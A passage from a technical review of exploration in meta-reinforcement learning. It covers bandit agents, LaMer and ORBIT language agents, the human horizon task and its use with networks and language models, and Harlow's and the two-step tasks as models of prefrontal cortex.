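The network gives the same values for the same record, so the variation would have to come from details of the record. Hataya and Imaizumi's *Transformers as Stochastic Optimizers*, which Rentschler and Roberts cite in support, shows in theory that transformers can generate random numbers by extracting randomness from their input. The mechanism is therefore possible, but the theory does not show that this network uses it.

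Rentschler and Roberts's own evidence comes from running the agent many times on the same bandit. Before each run, they filled its memory with a different record of random play. The agent's choices differed between runs at first and became more alike as it gained experience. But a player that always takes the arm with the best record would show a similar pattern, because its early choices depend on which pulls happened to win.

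The description also leaves out that Thompson sampling draws from the agent's belief about each arm's average reward. This belief narrows with experience, while the spread of the rewards themselves stays the same. If an agent knew for certain that two arms won 90% and 10% of the time, drawing a win or a loss for each and picking the higher (with ties broken at random) would still choose the worse arm 10% of the time, however long the agent played. To match Thompson sampling, the network's values would have to vary with its uncertainty about the average and not with the random outcome of a single pull.

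Deep Q-learning penalises the noise that pseudo-Thompson sampling relies on. It minimises squared error, so if a value equals the correct average plus noise of variance σ², the noise adds σ² to the error. Pseudo-Thompson sampling would therefore be a remaining imperfection that longer training should reduce. Comparing the agent's choices at several points in training would test this.

Unlike training for average values, training on examples of the best action, as in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), favors the kind of randomness used in Thompson sampling. The most accurate prediction gives each arm its current probability of being best, which is also the probability that Thompson sampling would choose it.

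### Greedy play as a simpler explanation

The bandit result may need no special mechanism, because greedy play also samples several arms, without giving up immediate reward. Suppose each arm's win probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Every untried arm then has an estimate of 1/2, and a greedy player leaves its first arm as soon as losses outnumber wins (if it stays when estimates are tied). An arm with a win probability p of 1/2 or less eventually reaches that point for certain, and a better arm does so with probability (1 − p)/p. Averaged over all arms, the chance of leaving is

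$$\frac{1}{2} + \int_{1/2}^{1} \frac{1-p}{p}\,dp = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The greedy player therefore tries a second arm in about 69% of long blocks and a third arm in about 48%.

This is enough for a good score. On the same scale from random play to perfect knowledge, greedy play scores about 0.48 in Duan and colleagues' results for five arms and ten pulls, compared with 0.51 for RL² and 0.21 for Thompson sampling. With 100 pulls, greedy play and Thompson sampling both score about 0.74, and RL² scores 0.86. Rentschler and Roberts's blocks of about 30 pulls are between these two lengths. They compared their agent with a player that sometimes picks an arm at random, but not with plain greedy play.

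*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) likewise found that greedy play can beat UCB when the horizon is short enough relative to the number of arms, while UCB wins over long horizons. A greedy player can settle on a mediocre arm and never find out that another is better. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved that this failure occurs across a broad range of bandits. In blocks of 30 pulls, the loss from such mistakes has little time to build up.

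Two bandits from earlier experiments, Norman and Clune's with a safe arm and Wang and colleagues' with a revealing arm, would separate the explanations:

| Task | Greedy play | Thompson sampling | Weighing later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arm pays 0.5, others average 0 | Never tries the others | Tries the others | Tries the others if enough pulls remain |
| Arm 11 reveals the target | Never pulls arm 11 | Never pulls arm 11 | Pulls arm 11 first, unless only one pull remains |

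An agent trained without credit for later pulls should avoid the unknown arms in the first task if it plays greedily, but it should try them if its values vary as Rentschler and Roberts suggest. An agent trained with credit for later pulls should also learn to pull arm 11.

Their training method would suit this experiment because the agent learns from recorded random play, which includes informative actions whatever the agent's current policy. The agent therefore cannot fall into the training trap that Norman and Clune describe. If it still kept to the safe arm when later pulls counted, that trap could not be the reason.

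### Why the grid suffers more

In Frozen Lake, removing credit for later episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408. The agent still received credit within each episode, so it had a reason to look for the goal, as VariBAD's agent did in its dark grid. But it no longer had a reason to risk a known reward to find a faster route.

Suppose the agent knows an eight-step route, worth 1/8. A possible shortcut would take four steps and earn 1/4, but if it fails the agent falls into a hole and earns nothing. If only the current episode counts, the shortcut is worth trying when it has more than a 50% chance of working. In the standard training setup, each later episode counts about 0.87 times as much as the one before (a discount of 0.9 multiplied by the 29/30 chance that the block continues). Later episodes together then count about 6.7 times as much as the current one, so a 12% chance is enough.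 When the chance is between 12% and 50%, trying the shortcut gives up expected immediate reward for information.

The drop in the grid score is the study's best evidence that later reward supports exploration, but Rentschler and Roberts did not record choices like this one. They define exploration as gathering information and measure it mainly by total reward, because they reason that agents that explore find better strategies. A lower score could come from fewer risky attempts, poorer use of what the agent found, or less accurate value estimates. The size of the drop is uncertain too. They also report that the agent closed 55.2% of the gap between random and perfect play, apparently with the same settings. From that baseline, removing credit for later reward would lower the score by about 0.14 instead of 0.26.

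Their maps of where the agent spent its time are more direct evidence, but they cover only ten runs in one 4 × 4 grid. In the first three episodes, the agent spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the one below it. Rentschler and Roberts describe this period as wide exploration, but the agent was probably walking into walls much of the time, which they identify as its most serious fault. It spent about 9% of its steps in holes in those episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode on, so it clearly learned to avoid them. Over the same period, it spent more time on squares further from the start and began to reach the goal. In some runs it never found a goal, and in others it found one early by chance and stopped exploring.

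These results are harder to interpret because the agent's memory already contained random play when testing began. If that play came from the same grid or bandit, the experimenters had already done some of the exploring, and the agent could do well just by using the results. Play from other tasks would not have given it this help. Starting some runs with an empty memory and others with records from a different task would show how much the agent discovers for itself.

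*RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, suggests that the help can matter a great deal. They trained a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Frozen Lake with no credit for later episodes. When the model chose its own actions from the start, it tended to settle into poor routes. They therefore forced random moves during the first twenty episodes on each map, gradually reducing the share of random moves from all to none. Even then, most failures came from not exploring the whole map. The agent nearly always avoided holes but walked the same loop until its time ran out.

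Any variation in that model's values was too little for a thorough search. Rentschler and Roberts suggested giving actions credit for their effect on future episodes, which later helped in the grid. But the two agents also differed in size, training data and reward, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of that credit.

### Language models trained on one attempt or several

Research on language agents often makes a related comparison between a model trained on single attempts and one trained on several attempts at the same task. In LaMer, the discount between attempts, normally 0.6, sets how much later attempts count. Setting it to zero would match Rentschler and Roberts's test. Jiang and colleagues say that a higher value encourages more exploration, but they report only success rates for the different values they compare.

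Training on single attempts removes this credit and also gives the model no practice in using a record of earlier failures. If the model then does worse on later attempts, either difference could be responsible. When Xiao and colleagues removed only the credit from their search agent, its average accuracy fell by about two points.

In LaMer's main comparison, the single-attempt model could not see its earlier attempts even in testing. Jiang and colleagues later gave it LaMer's kind of memory, and its success within three attempts changed as follows:

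| Task | Single attempts, no memory | Single attempts, with memory | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 44.1% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 55.1% | 60.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 75.2% | 74.0% | 89.1% |

Access to memory accounts for about a third of LaMer's lead in Sokoban, just over a quarter in Minesweeper and none in WebShop. Training across attempts evidently contributes to the lead as well, but it could do so by improving the agent's use of memory, its exploration or both.

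Results on Sokoban give a reason to suspect that LaMer's gains come from better use of earlier attempts. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can see the whole board from the start, so a failed attempt reveals nothing hidden about the task, though it can show the model where its plan went wrong. LaMer's success rate still rose from 42.4% on the first attempt to 55.9% within three. A model can therefore improve after a failure without having used the first attempt to look for information.

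LaMer's weaker first attempts in Minesweeper and WebShop look more like a sacrifice of immediate reward, but the pattern did not hold when Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen3-4B. With Llama, LaMer beat single-attempt training on the first attempt, by 47.7% to 39.1% in Minesweeper and 17.6% to 5.9% in Sokoban, and it stayed ahead on later attempts.

Jiang and colleagues infer exploration from how varied the models' behaviour is. They sampled several runs of each task, grouped the identical ones and calculated the entropy across the groups, which is higher when runs are more varied. The original model varied most, followed by LaMer and then the single-attempt model. But the original model solved only 4.5% of Minesweeper boards on its first attempt, so variety alone is a poor sign of useful exploration. The measure also compares separate samples, so it does not show whether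 a model picks actions for what they reveal. A model that chose the same highly informative opening every time would get a low score.

Experimenters could help separate gathering information from using it by giving LaMer and the single-attempt model each other's failed first attempts on the same boards. If LaMer's attempts helped both models more than the other set did, they would contain more useful information. If LaMer outperformed the single-attempt model whichever set both were given, its advantage would lie in using the information.

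### New places after a failure

Lin and colleagues looked more closely at what their models did after failing. Their method, ORBIT, counts success on each of the three attempts equally, so a weaker first attempt is worthwhile if the second and third together gain more than the first loses. The table shows the average number of new positions the 8-billion-parameter models visited in an unfamiliar maze, with at most nine moves per attempt.

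| Model | Second attempt, after one failure | Third attempt, after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Trained on single attempts | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 4.69 | 1.48 |

Single-attempt training, with no credit for later attempts, produced about 81% of ORBIT's increase on the second attempt and 61% on the third. This may be because a route that has failed once is likely to fail again, so even a model rewarded only for the current attempt should try a different one.

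The counts therefore measure more varied and probably better-directed attempts, but they do not measure any immediate reward given up. They are also hard to compare between models, because each average covers only the mazes that the model failed. The mazes a stronger model fails are harder, and a model that visited more positions on its first attempt has fewer new ones left to visit.

Training across attempts made a larger difference in Mastermind, another game that the models had not trained on. The player guesses a three-digit code, using digits from 1 to 6 without repeats, and learns after each guess how many digits are correct and how many are in the right place. The code stays the same for three attempts of three guesses each. On the third attempt, ORBIT succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 27% for the original model and 21% for the single-attempt version.

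Even this result does not require the model to give up an early success. There are only 120 possible codes, and a player who always guesses one that fits the evidence will usually find the code within nine guesses. Each of these guesses could win immediately and also narrows the possibilities. The player mainly needs to remember the evidence and reason from it correctly. Lin and colleagues also told the model to use information from earlier attempts to succeed faster, but did not tell it to use early attempts to gather that information.

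*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes language-model tasks that set a known penalty for gathering information. The model can explore, for example by querying part of a data file, or commit to an answer, which ends the task. The more it explores, the smaller its reward for success. LaMer's and ORBIT's tasks set no such penalty, and Yang and colleagues' MAGE was trained on some of the same games as LaMer.

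Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly, and a query would raise that to 80%. If querying reduces the reward for success by 10%, the model should query, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 is more than 0.6. If querying reduces the reward by 30%, the expected reward is only 0.56, and the model should answer immediately. Further attempts at the same task could make querying worthwhile even with the 30% reduction, but only for a model trained to maximize total reward across attempts. Suppose there is one later attempt, in which the model could reuse the query's result at full reward. Querying would then have an expected total reward of 0.56 + 0.8 = 1.36, compared with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for answering immediately, if the first answer brought no feedback.

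## The horizon task in people, trained networks and language models

Most of the experiments so far measured an agent's total reward and tried to infer from it why the agent explored. The "horizon task", a psychology experiment published by Robert Wilson, Andra Geana and colleagues in 2014, measures more directly how much reward people will give up for information. It also tests whether they give up more when they have more chances to use that information.

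The player chooses between two slot machines to earn as many points as possible. Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points, varying around its own average with a standard deviation of 8. One machine's average is 40 or 60, and the other's is 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points higher or lower. The computer dictates the first four choices of every game. In some games the player plays each machine twice (equal information), and in others one machine once and the other three times (unequal information). The player then makes one or six free choices, and can see from the start how many there will be.

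In an ordinary bandit task, people choose freely and keep playing the machine that pays well, so the machine they know least about usually also looks worse. If they try it, they may want information or may have chosen carelessly. In the horizon task, the number of forced plays doesn't depend on what a machine pays, so the less familiar machine is as likely to look better as worse. After the first free choice, players' own preferences determine what they learn, so the main analysis uses only that choice.

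### Telling an information bonus from noise

Players make their first free choice after seeing the same kind of evidence in short and long games. In a short game they can't use what that choice reveals, while in a long game they can use it in five more choices. If people explore in a directed way, they should be more likely in long games to choose the machine they have played only once. If they explore at random, they should choose the lower-paying machine more often in long games, even when they have played both machines equally often. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, using short games as a baseline controls for how much a person likes or dislikes ambiguity in general, and for how variable their choices are anyway.

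Wilson and colleagues fitted a simple choice model to each person, separately for each horizon. The probability of choosing machine a over machine b is

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\Delta R + \alpha\,\Delta I + B}{\eta}\right)}$$

where ΔR is how many more points a has paid on average than b in the forced plays. ΔI is 1 if a is the less-played machine, −1 if it is the more-played one, and 0 if the two are equal. B is a bias towards one side of the screen. The information bonus α measures directed exploration, and the decision noise η measures random exploration.

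Because the model adds α to a difference in points, α is itself a number of points. It is the lead that the familiar machine needs before the player is equally likely to choose either one. In the original experiment, people in long games chose the less-played machine half of the time even when it had paid 8 points less, which corresponds to a bonus of about 8. The other values in this example are only illustrative. They show how often a player would choose a machine that is 6 points behind, ignoring any bias towards one side:

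| Free choices | Bonus α | Noise η | Less-played machine, 6 points behind | Equally familiar machine, 6 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 4 | 22% | 18% |
| Six | 8 | 8 | 56% | 32% |

More noise moves the probability of every choice towards 50% but never past it. A large enough bonus can make the player prefer the machine that has paid less.

The 8 points slightly overstate the immediate reward people give up, because part of any observed gap is luck. A player who knew how the task sets the averages would expect a machine that is 8 points behind after one play to be about 7 points worse. Even if a single play settled which machine was better, it would add only about 1.2 points to each of the five later choices, or 6 in total. People therefore seem to give up more reward than the information can return. Wilson and colleagues reached the same conclusion by fitting their model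 to simulated optimal play, which had a smaller bonus than people did and no decision noise.

### How the horizon changes people's choices

The original experiment had 31 students, who each played 320 games. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 had a larger information bonus in long games than in short ones, and 28 had more decision noise in long games.

*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled the original data with data from later studies, covering 1,392 people aged 10 to 74 and 169,376 games. Both the bonus and the noise again increased with the horizon. The average increase in the bonus was about 0.4 times its standard deviation across people, compared with about 0.9 in the original experiment. Part of that drop may come from less precise estimates, because people in the pooled data played an average of about 122 games each. The pooled sample is also much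 more varied than a group of students. The analysis is not a fully independent replication, because it includes the original data and Wilson is one of its authors.

Other studies suggest that the two kinds of exploration are separate processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected only directed exploration. How steeply people discount delayed rewards is also related only to directed exploration, as the title of *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* states. This fits the idea that directed exploration depends on the value of later reward. However, the measures may have little to do with broader traits. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality and psychiatric assessments*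 reports that exploration can be measured across different bandit tasks, but found no link to such traits.

A more basic criticism is that the noise term, η, absorbs whatever the other terms in the choice model fail to predict, so people who followed a complicated but fixed rule would also look random. In an earlier experiment, people played identical games more than once. Some of the variability in their choices was the same each time, so that part wasn't random, but much of the variability remained unexplained.

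Luo and colleagues looked for a hidden rule by training neural networks to predict people's choices. The networks fitted the data better than the choice model, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of up to 0.385 against 0.217, but long games remained harder to predict than short ones. With information about who was playing, the networks correctly predicted 81.9% of first free choices in short games and 75.9% in long ones. This gap of 6 percentage points was almost the same as the choice model's 6.1. The gap was also present in people's first game, so practice doesn't explain it.

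This is good evidence against a hidden rule based on the rewards and choices in the data. But as Luo and colleagues point out, the networks could not use anything the experimenters did not record, such as eye movements, boredom or fidgeting.

They also found that people became more predictable over the six free choices of a long game, which they link to the shrinking horizon. This is weaker evidence for an effect of horizon, because people also learn more about the machines as they play, which makes the better one easier to recognise.

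Random exploration in people thus doesn't fit neatly into either of the usual categories. It increases when information is more useful, so it isn't just incidental wandering, but it doesn't aim at the option that would provide the most information. An optimal player wouldn't explore randomly, but the right information bonus is difficult to calculate, and *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that a suitable amount of noise can come close to optimal performance.

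### An RL² agent on the same task

At least one group has trained RL²-type agents on the horizon task itself. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know whether people explore as they do because they make the best use of limited mental resources. They trained recurrent networks to maximise total reward, but limited how much information the weights could contain:

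$$\max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W\mid\Lambda)\,\|\,p(W)\big) \le C$$

Here the weights W are drawn at random from a distribution q, and training adjusts q's parameters Λ. The KL term measures how far q has moved from a starting distribution p. It also equals the number of nats needed to describe the weights (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The network can implement only a simple strategy when the limit C is small, but can approach the Bayes-optimal policy when C is large.

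For the horizon task, Binz and Schulz trained networks with limits from 100 to 10,000 nats. The networks chose the less-played machine more often in long games, and the horizon accounted for about 20% of the variation in that behaviour. They also chose the lower-paying of two equally familiar machines more often in these games, but the horizon accounted for only about 3% of the variation in that choice. Training on reward can therefore produce both effects seen in people, without any bonus for information.

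These measures are simple choice rates, not fitted values of α and η, and noise can affect the first one. If an agent tends to avoid the less-played machine, noisier choices alone will make it choose that machine more often. Noise changed so little with the horizon here that it probably explains only a small part of the result. The rates also don't show how many points the networks gave up for information, or whether they gave up the right number.

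The interpretation also depends on whether the same network played both game lengths. If it did, and its inputs included the number of choices left, its behaviour changed with how useful the information was. If a separate network was trained for each length, the result shows only that training fits a strategy to the horizon, as in several earlier experiments.

In a study of 147 people aged 12 to 28, the horizon's effect on directed exploration grew during adolescence, while its effect on random exploration stayed the same. Networks allowed a longer description length (more nats) differed from networks allowed a shorter one in the same way, although the change in directed exploration was only about half as large as in people. Making the rewards noisier during training reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. People also made more random choices overall than the networks.

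Binz and Schulz fitted their model to individual choices in a different task, an ordinary two-armed bandit that 44 people played for 20 rounds of ten pulls. The model described the choices of 32 of them better than any alternative, including Thompson sampling, UCB and a mixture of strategies. On this bandit, networks limited to fewer than about 100 nats chose noisily and followed the estimated rewards only loosely. With higher limits, their choices looked increasingly like Thompson sampling, and from about 1,000 nats they also slightly preferred uncertain arms. These labels describe only the choices. As with pseudo-Thompson sampling, a network's choices can look like Thompson sampling even if it doesn't sample from a belief.

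A third comparison used a gambling task with four arms. Networks with few nats preferred arms with large wins and even larger average losses, as do people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. Binz and Schulz suggest that a limited agent learns the steady wins first because they are easier to estimate than the occasional losses.

### Language models

GPT-3 was one of the first language models to play the horizon task. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Binz and Schulz described the games to it in words. It earned more than people did, with an average regret of 2.72 points per choice against their 3.24. But it showed neither horizon effect. It was no more likely to choose the less-played machine in long games than in short ones, and its choices depended on the difference in rewards about equally at both horizons. GPT-3 tended to choose whichever machine had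 appeared more often in the forced plays. Binz and Schulz attribute this partly to its training on predicting text, in which a recent phrase is likely to appear again.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in newer models. Of seven well-known models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, all but one scored higher than the average person on the horizon task. Most explored less than people, though one version of Llama 2 made more random choices. In both studies the experimenters set the models' temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from their answers. That makes the lack of random exploration less surprising, but it would not have stopped a model from preferring the less-played machine in long games.

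*Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced a version of Llama 3.1 trained on people's choices in 160 experiments, including the horizon task. The model then played the task by itself, and its own choices were fed back to it. The paper concluded that it behaved much like people.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, disagree. They found that Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a simple learning model built for such tasks. But when Centaur played by itself, it reproduced neither the effects of the horizon nor people's tendency to choose the better machine more often as a long game goes on. They explain the contrast with the example of a model that always repeats the last choice. It would predict most choices of a person who rarely switches, but it could not play the game sensibly.

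This test doesn't settle whether Centaur has an information bonus that grows with the horizon. It measured how often Centaur chose the machine with the higher true average, which depends on noise and how well the model learns as well as on exploration. The first free choice in unequal games would have been a better test.

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) used that choice to test eight models, including Minitaur, a smaller relative of Centaur. Most of the models were small or built to return a quick decision without written reasoning. Hou gave the models the histories of six people and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each machine with the people's choices. The people chose the less-played machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six free choices than when they had one. The probability that the models assigned to that machine changed by between −0.49 and 2.62 points,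 and the difference from people was statistically reliable for every model.

The sample was only six people, and the models responded to human histories instead of playing by themselves. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a model can predict choices well and still miss the horizon effect. On the standard measure of prediction error, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.693, Minitaur scored 0.409, a model called Nox scored 0.408, and a simple learning model fitted to other people's choices scored 0.400. A model can score well without taking the horizon into account because most choices in this task depend mainly on which machine has paid more.

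Reward was no better as a measure of whether a model valued information. When Nox played by itself, it chose the better machine 86% of the time, more than any other open model. Minitaur chose it 71.7% of the time when its answers included some randomness and 84% when it always gave its most probable answer, a change that had nothing to do with the value of information.

None of these tests shows a language model whose information bonus grows with the horizon as much as people's does, but they leave out the strongest recent models. Hou did include a Claude model that reasons before answering. It predicted people's choices slightly better than any of the other models (0.390), but it was not in the comparison between horizons.

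### What the task could show about a meta-RL agent

With a network, unlike with a person, an experimenter can copy the memory after the four forced plays and repeat the first free choice with only the number of remaining choices changed. Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their clue-buying transformer. As in the proposed tests with arm 11, one network would have to train on both lengths and receive the number of choices left. The experimenter could then raise the familiar machine's past payoffs point by point until the network switched to it. This would measure how many points the network would give up for information, even if its choices contained no noise.

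Different kinds of agent should then behave differently:

| Agent | Preference for the less-played machine | Noise in choices |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the price against later use | Grows with the horizon | Little at either horizon |
| Seeks information for its own sake | The same at both horizons | Little at either horizon |
| Always tries the less-played machine first | The same at both horizons | Little at either horizon |
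| Thompson sampling | None | The same at both horizons |
| Explores only through noise | None | May grow with the horizon |

The test doesn't separate curiosity from habit, because neither responds to the horizon. Raising the familiar machine's payoffs would help distinguish them, since a curious agent should switch to that machine once the payoffs are high enough, while an agent with a rigid habit would not. Testing only two game lengths also wouldn't rule out that the agent has a separate habit for each length. A harder test would use games with two, three or four free choices, which the network had never seen in training. An agent that weighs the points it loses now against the later use of the information should give up more points in these games than in the short game and fewer than in the long one.

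Almost none of this would show up in total reward. An agent with six choices could try the less-played machine once and then stay with whichever machine looks better. By a rough calculation, the trial is worthwhile if that machine seems less than about 3 points worse. The machines are seldom that close, so deciding correctly adds only about 0.2 points to an average long game with unequal information, in which six choices earn more than 300. An agent that wrongly applied the same 3-point threshold in short games would lose only about 0.1 points per game. This also helps explain how GPT-3 could earn more than people while ignoring the horizon. People's extra noise and oversized bonus reduced their reward by more than good exploration could add.

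The small stakes also make training harder. An RL² agent has little to gain from learning the right bonus, so if it failed to learn one, the cause might be a weak training signal rather than an inability to weigh information against reward. Longer games, with 50 free choices instead of six, would strengthen the signal.

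## Harlow's task and the two-step task as models of prefrontal cortex

Psychologists designed the horizon task to measure exploration. Harlow's task and the two-step task are older and measure how well a learner uses what it has found out. Researchers have trained networks on these two tasks to support the idea that the brain does meta-RL.

### Dopamine as the trainer of a second learner

In the standard account of how the brain learns from reward, dopamine neurons signal a prediction error,

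$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where r_t is the reward, V_t is the future reward the brain expected beforehand, and V_{t+1} is what it expects afterwards. A surprising reward makes δ positive, which strengthens the connections behind the action that led to it. A missing reward makes δ negative and weakens them.

Two findings fit this account poorly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, encode recent choices, rewards and values, as if this region had its own learning process. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of a task's structure that simple reinforcement would not provide.

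In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to become a second learning system. They treat the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it as one recurrent network, which receives information about recent actions and rewards. Over many related tasks, dopamine slowly adjusts the network's connections, like the outer loop of meta-RL. Within a task, the network learns through changes in its activity.

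In one of their simulations, the two processes learned at very different speeds. The task was a bandit whose payoffs were stable in some periods and changed often in others. With its weights frozen, the trained network revised its estimates faster in the changeable periods, as people do. Its learning rate, meaning how far each new outcome moved an estimate, was orders of magnitude higher than 0.00005, the learning rate used to adjust its weights during training.

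If the theory is right, an animal could learn from ordinary reward when to give up immediate reward for information, much as a network could. Harlow's task and the two-step task cannot show that animals learn this, because neither task requires the learner to give up reward for information.

### Harlow's task

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described an experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The same object covered the food for six trials, while the objects' left-right positions varied at random. Harlow then brought in two new objects. At first the monkeys were slow to settle on the right object in each pair. The first choice in each pair had to be a guess, but after a lot of practice the monkeys used its outcome to choose correctly from the second trial on.

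In 2016, Wang and colleagues turned this into a task on a simulated screen. The agent first earned a reward of 0.2 by keeping its view on a central cross. Two photographs then appeared, and the agent chose one by turning towards it. Throughout a block of ten trials, one photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other −1. The agent was trained on 1,000 photographs and tested on 1,000 new ones.

The successful networks chose the right photograph on every trial after the first, even if their first choice was wrong. With the best settings, 43% of training runs with two stacked LSTMs reached the highest possible score, compared with 26% with a single LSTM. The runs differed only in their random starting point, so training on reward can produce this one-trial learning but often fails to. In the 2018 version, which had six trials per block, 14 of 50 networks succeeded.

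The networks also learned much more slowly than the monkeys, which mastered the task within about 300 pairs of objects. The median successful network in 2018 needed another 4,875 blocks after it began to beat chance.

The researchers checked whether the networks relied on a shortcut. In one variation, one photograph stayed the same throughout a block while the other was new on every trial. The repeated photograph could be either the right or the wrong choice, so always picking the familiar one would not work. The same kind of network also solved this harder version.

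These results show that the agent uses information quickly, but it gives up no reward to get that information. Before the first choice, each photograph has an expected reward of 0, because 1 and −1 are equally likely. Choosing either one also reveals which is good, so neither offers more expected reward or more information than the other. A greedy player gets the best possible average total over ten trials, which is 9 (leaving out the reward for looking at the cross). It averages 0 on the first trial and gets 1 on each of the other nine.

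With a small change to the task, the agent would have to give up immediate reward to gather information, as in the game with machines A and B. Suppose one photograph is familiar and always gives 0.5, while the other is new and equally likely to give 1 on every trial of the block or −1 on every trial. An agent that can see how many trials are left should then try the new photograph only if more than two trials would remain afterwards.

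### The two-step task

The two-step task is meant to distinguish two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner repeats actions that led to reward, without representing where each action leads. A model-based learner represents where its actions tend to lead and uses this to plan.

Each trial of the two-step task starts with a choice between two actions, A and B. In the 2016 version, A led to state a with probability 0.75 and to state b with probability 0.25, and B did the reverse. One state gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better action therefore earned 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 on average, and the other earned 0.3. The state with the higher reward probability changed at random between blocks.

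This design was modified from the original two-step task, in which an action led to its usual state 70% of the time and the reward probabilities drifted slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed that planning earned no extra reward in the original task.

The standard analysis looks at how often the learner repeats its first action, depending on what happened on the previous trial:

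| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual state, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Unusual state, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Usual state, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Unusual state, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

Suppose the learner chooses A, reaches state b and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, while a model-based learner switches to B, which leads to b more reliably.

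The trained network behaved like the model-based learner, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. The 2018 paper repeated the result with transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, in blocks of 100 trials during which the better state could change. It also compared the network's prediction errors with those of a model-based and a model-free algorithm. The model-based errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors. The part of the model-free errors that was unrelated to the model-based errors accounted for essentially none.

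Again, the agent gives up no reward to learn. A reward in state a favours "a is better" by nine to one, and so does a missing reward in state b. The agent therefore learns as much from one state as from the other, and as much from either action. As in the bandits with linked arms, the action with the higher expected immediate reward is always the right choice.

### Planning or a well-trained habit

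*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) had already shown two ways a learner can produce the model-based pattern without planning.

The simpler strategy treats the last outcome as a cue and uses a fixed table with four entries to pick the next choice. The learner chooses A after a reward in state a or no reward in state b, and B after a reward in state b or no reward in state a.

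The more sophisticated strategy keeps a running estimate of which state is better and has a fixed response to each possibility. It never computes where an action would lead. In simulations with transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its reward did not differ significantly from a planner's. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for a standard model-free learner.

Analyzing the effect of earlier trials can distinguish the four-entry table from a planner, because the table uses only the last trial, but it can't distinguish the running estimate, since the influence of past outcomes fades gradually in both that strategy and a planner. Akam and colleagues could tell these two apart by fitting models to very large simulated datasets, but they warn that this would be harder with real ones. They also think strategies like the table and the running estimate are more likely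 after long training than in the usual human experiments, where people play about 200 trials and have had the task explained to them. A meta-RL network gets far more practice than that.

In 2016, Wang and colleagues accepted the objection and suspected that their network worked in much this way. The 2018 paper partly answers the objection by showing that outcomes from several trials back affected the network's choices, which rules out the four-entry table but not the running estimate. The match in prediction errors doesn't rule out the running estimate either, because the planner in that comparison also kept a running estimate of which state was better.

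A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need to plan in this task. The probability that a is the better state is enough to determine the best action, so a successfully trained agent could choose from that probability alone. Likewise, an agent that gives up reward for information, as with the first pull of arm 11, may act as a planner would without planning.

Akam and colleagues suggested occasionally swapping which state each action usually leads to, and *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version for mice that does this. A reward in state a then no longer always favors action A, so a fixed response to where rewards occur stops working. Both papers on the networks kept the transition probabilities fixed. Even with swaps, a network could learn a separate response for each of the four combinations of better state and transition rule.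 A stronger test would leave one combination out of training and then test the network on it.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

The 2018 paper compared its networks with the results of several earlier studies of animals and people. In one study, monkeys chose between two targets whose chances of giving juice changed from time to time. Neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and units in the trained network both encoded the last choice, the last reward and the current values of the targets.

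The network also reproduced a puzzling pattern in monkeys' dopamine signals. In the monkeys' task, only one of two targets gave juice at any time, and the two sometimes switched roles without warning. Once a monkey had seen one target change, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other, before the monkey had any new experience of it. The network's prediction errors changed in the same way, because its expectations came from recurrent activity that reflected what it had learned, that the two targets always switch together.

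Wang and colleagues looked for patterns similar to those in the data and did not tune the networks to match it closely. The comparisons show that one simple design can reproduce many findings, but other designs might too.

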